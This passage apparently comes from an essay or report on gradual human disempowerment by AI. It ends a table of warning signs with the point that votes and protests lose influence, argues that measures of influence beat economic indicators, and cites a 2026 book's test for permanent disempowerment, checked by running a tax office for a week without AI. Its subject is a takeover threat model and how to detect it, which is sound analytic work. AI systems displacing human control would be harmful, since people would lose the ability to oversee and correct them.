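| Democracy | Votes and protests change less than they used to | Weak parties or a divided public |

The last row is the most informative because it measures influence directly. The other rows mostly measure automation, which people may be happy with. Average growth and low unemployment don't rule out relative disempowerment, since the economy would look healthy in that case too.

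*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to get it back. A government could partly check the second condition by having a tax office work for a week without its AI systems. If the staff managed, even slowly, they could still take the work back. They could not do so if nobody remembered how to assess a tax return, even if they were still officially in charge.
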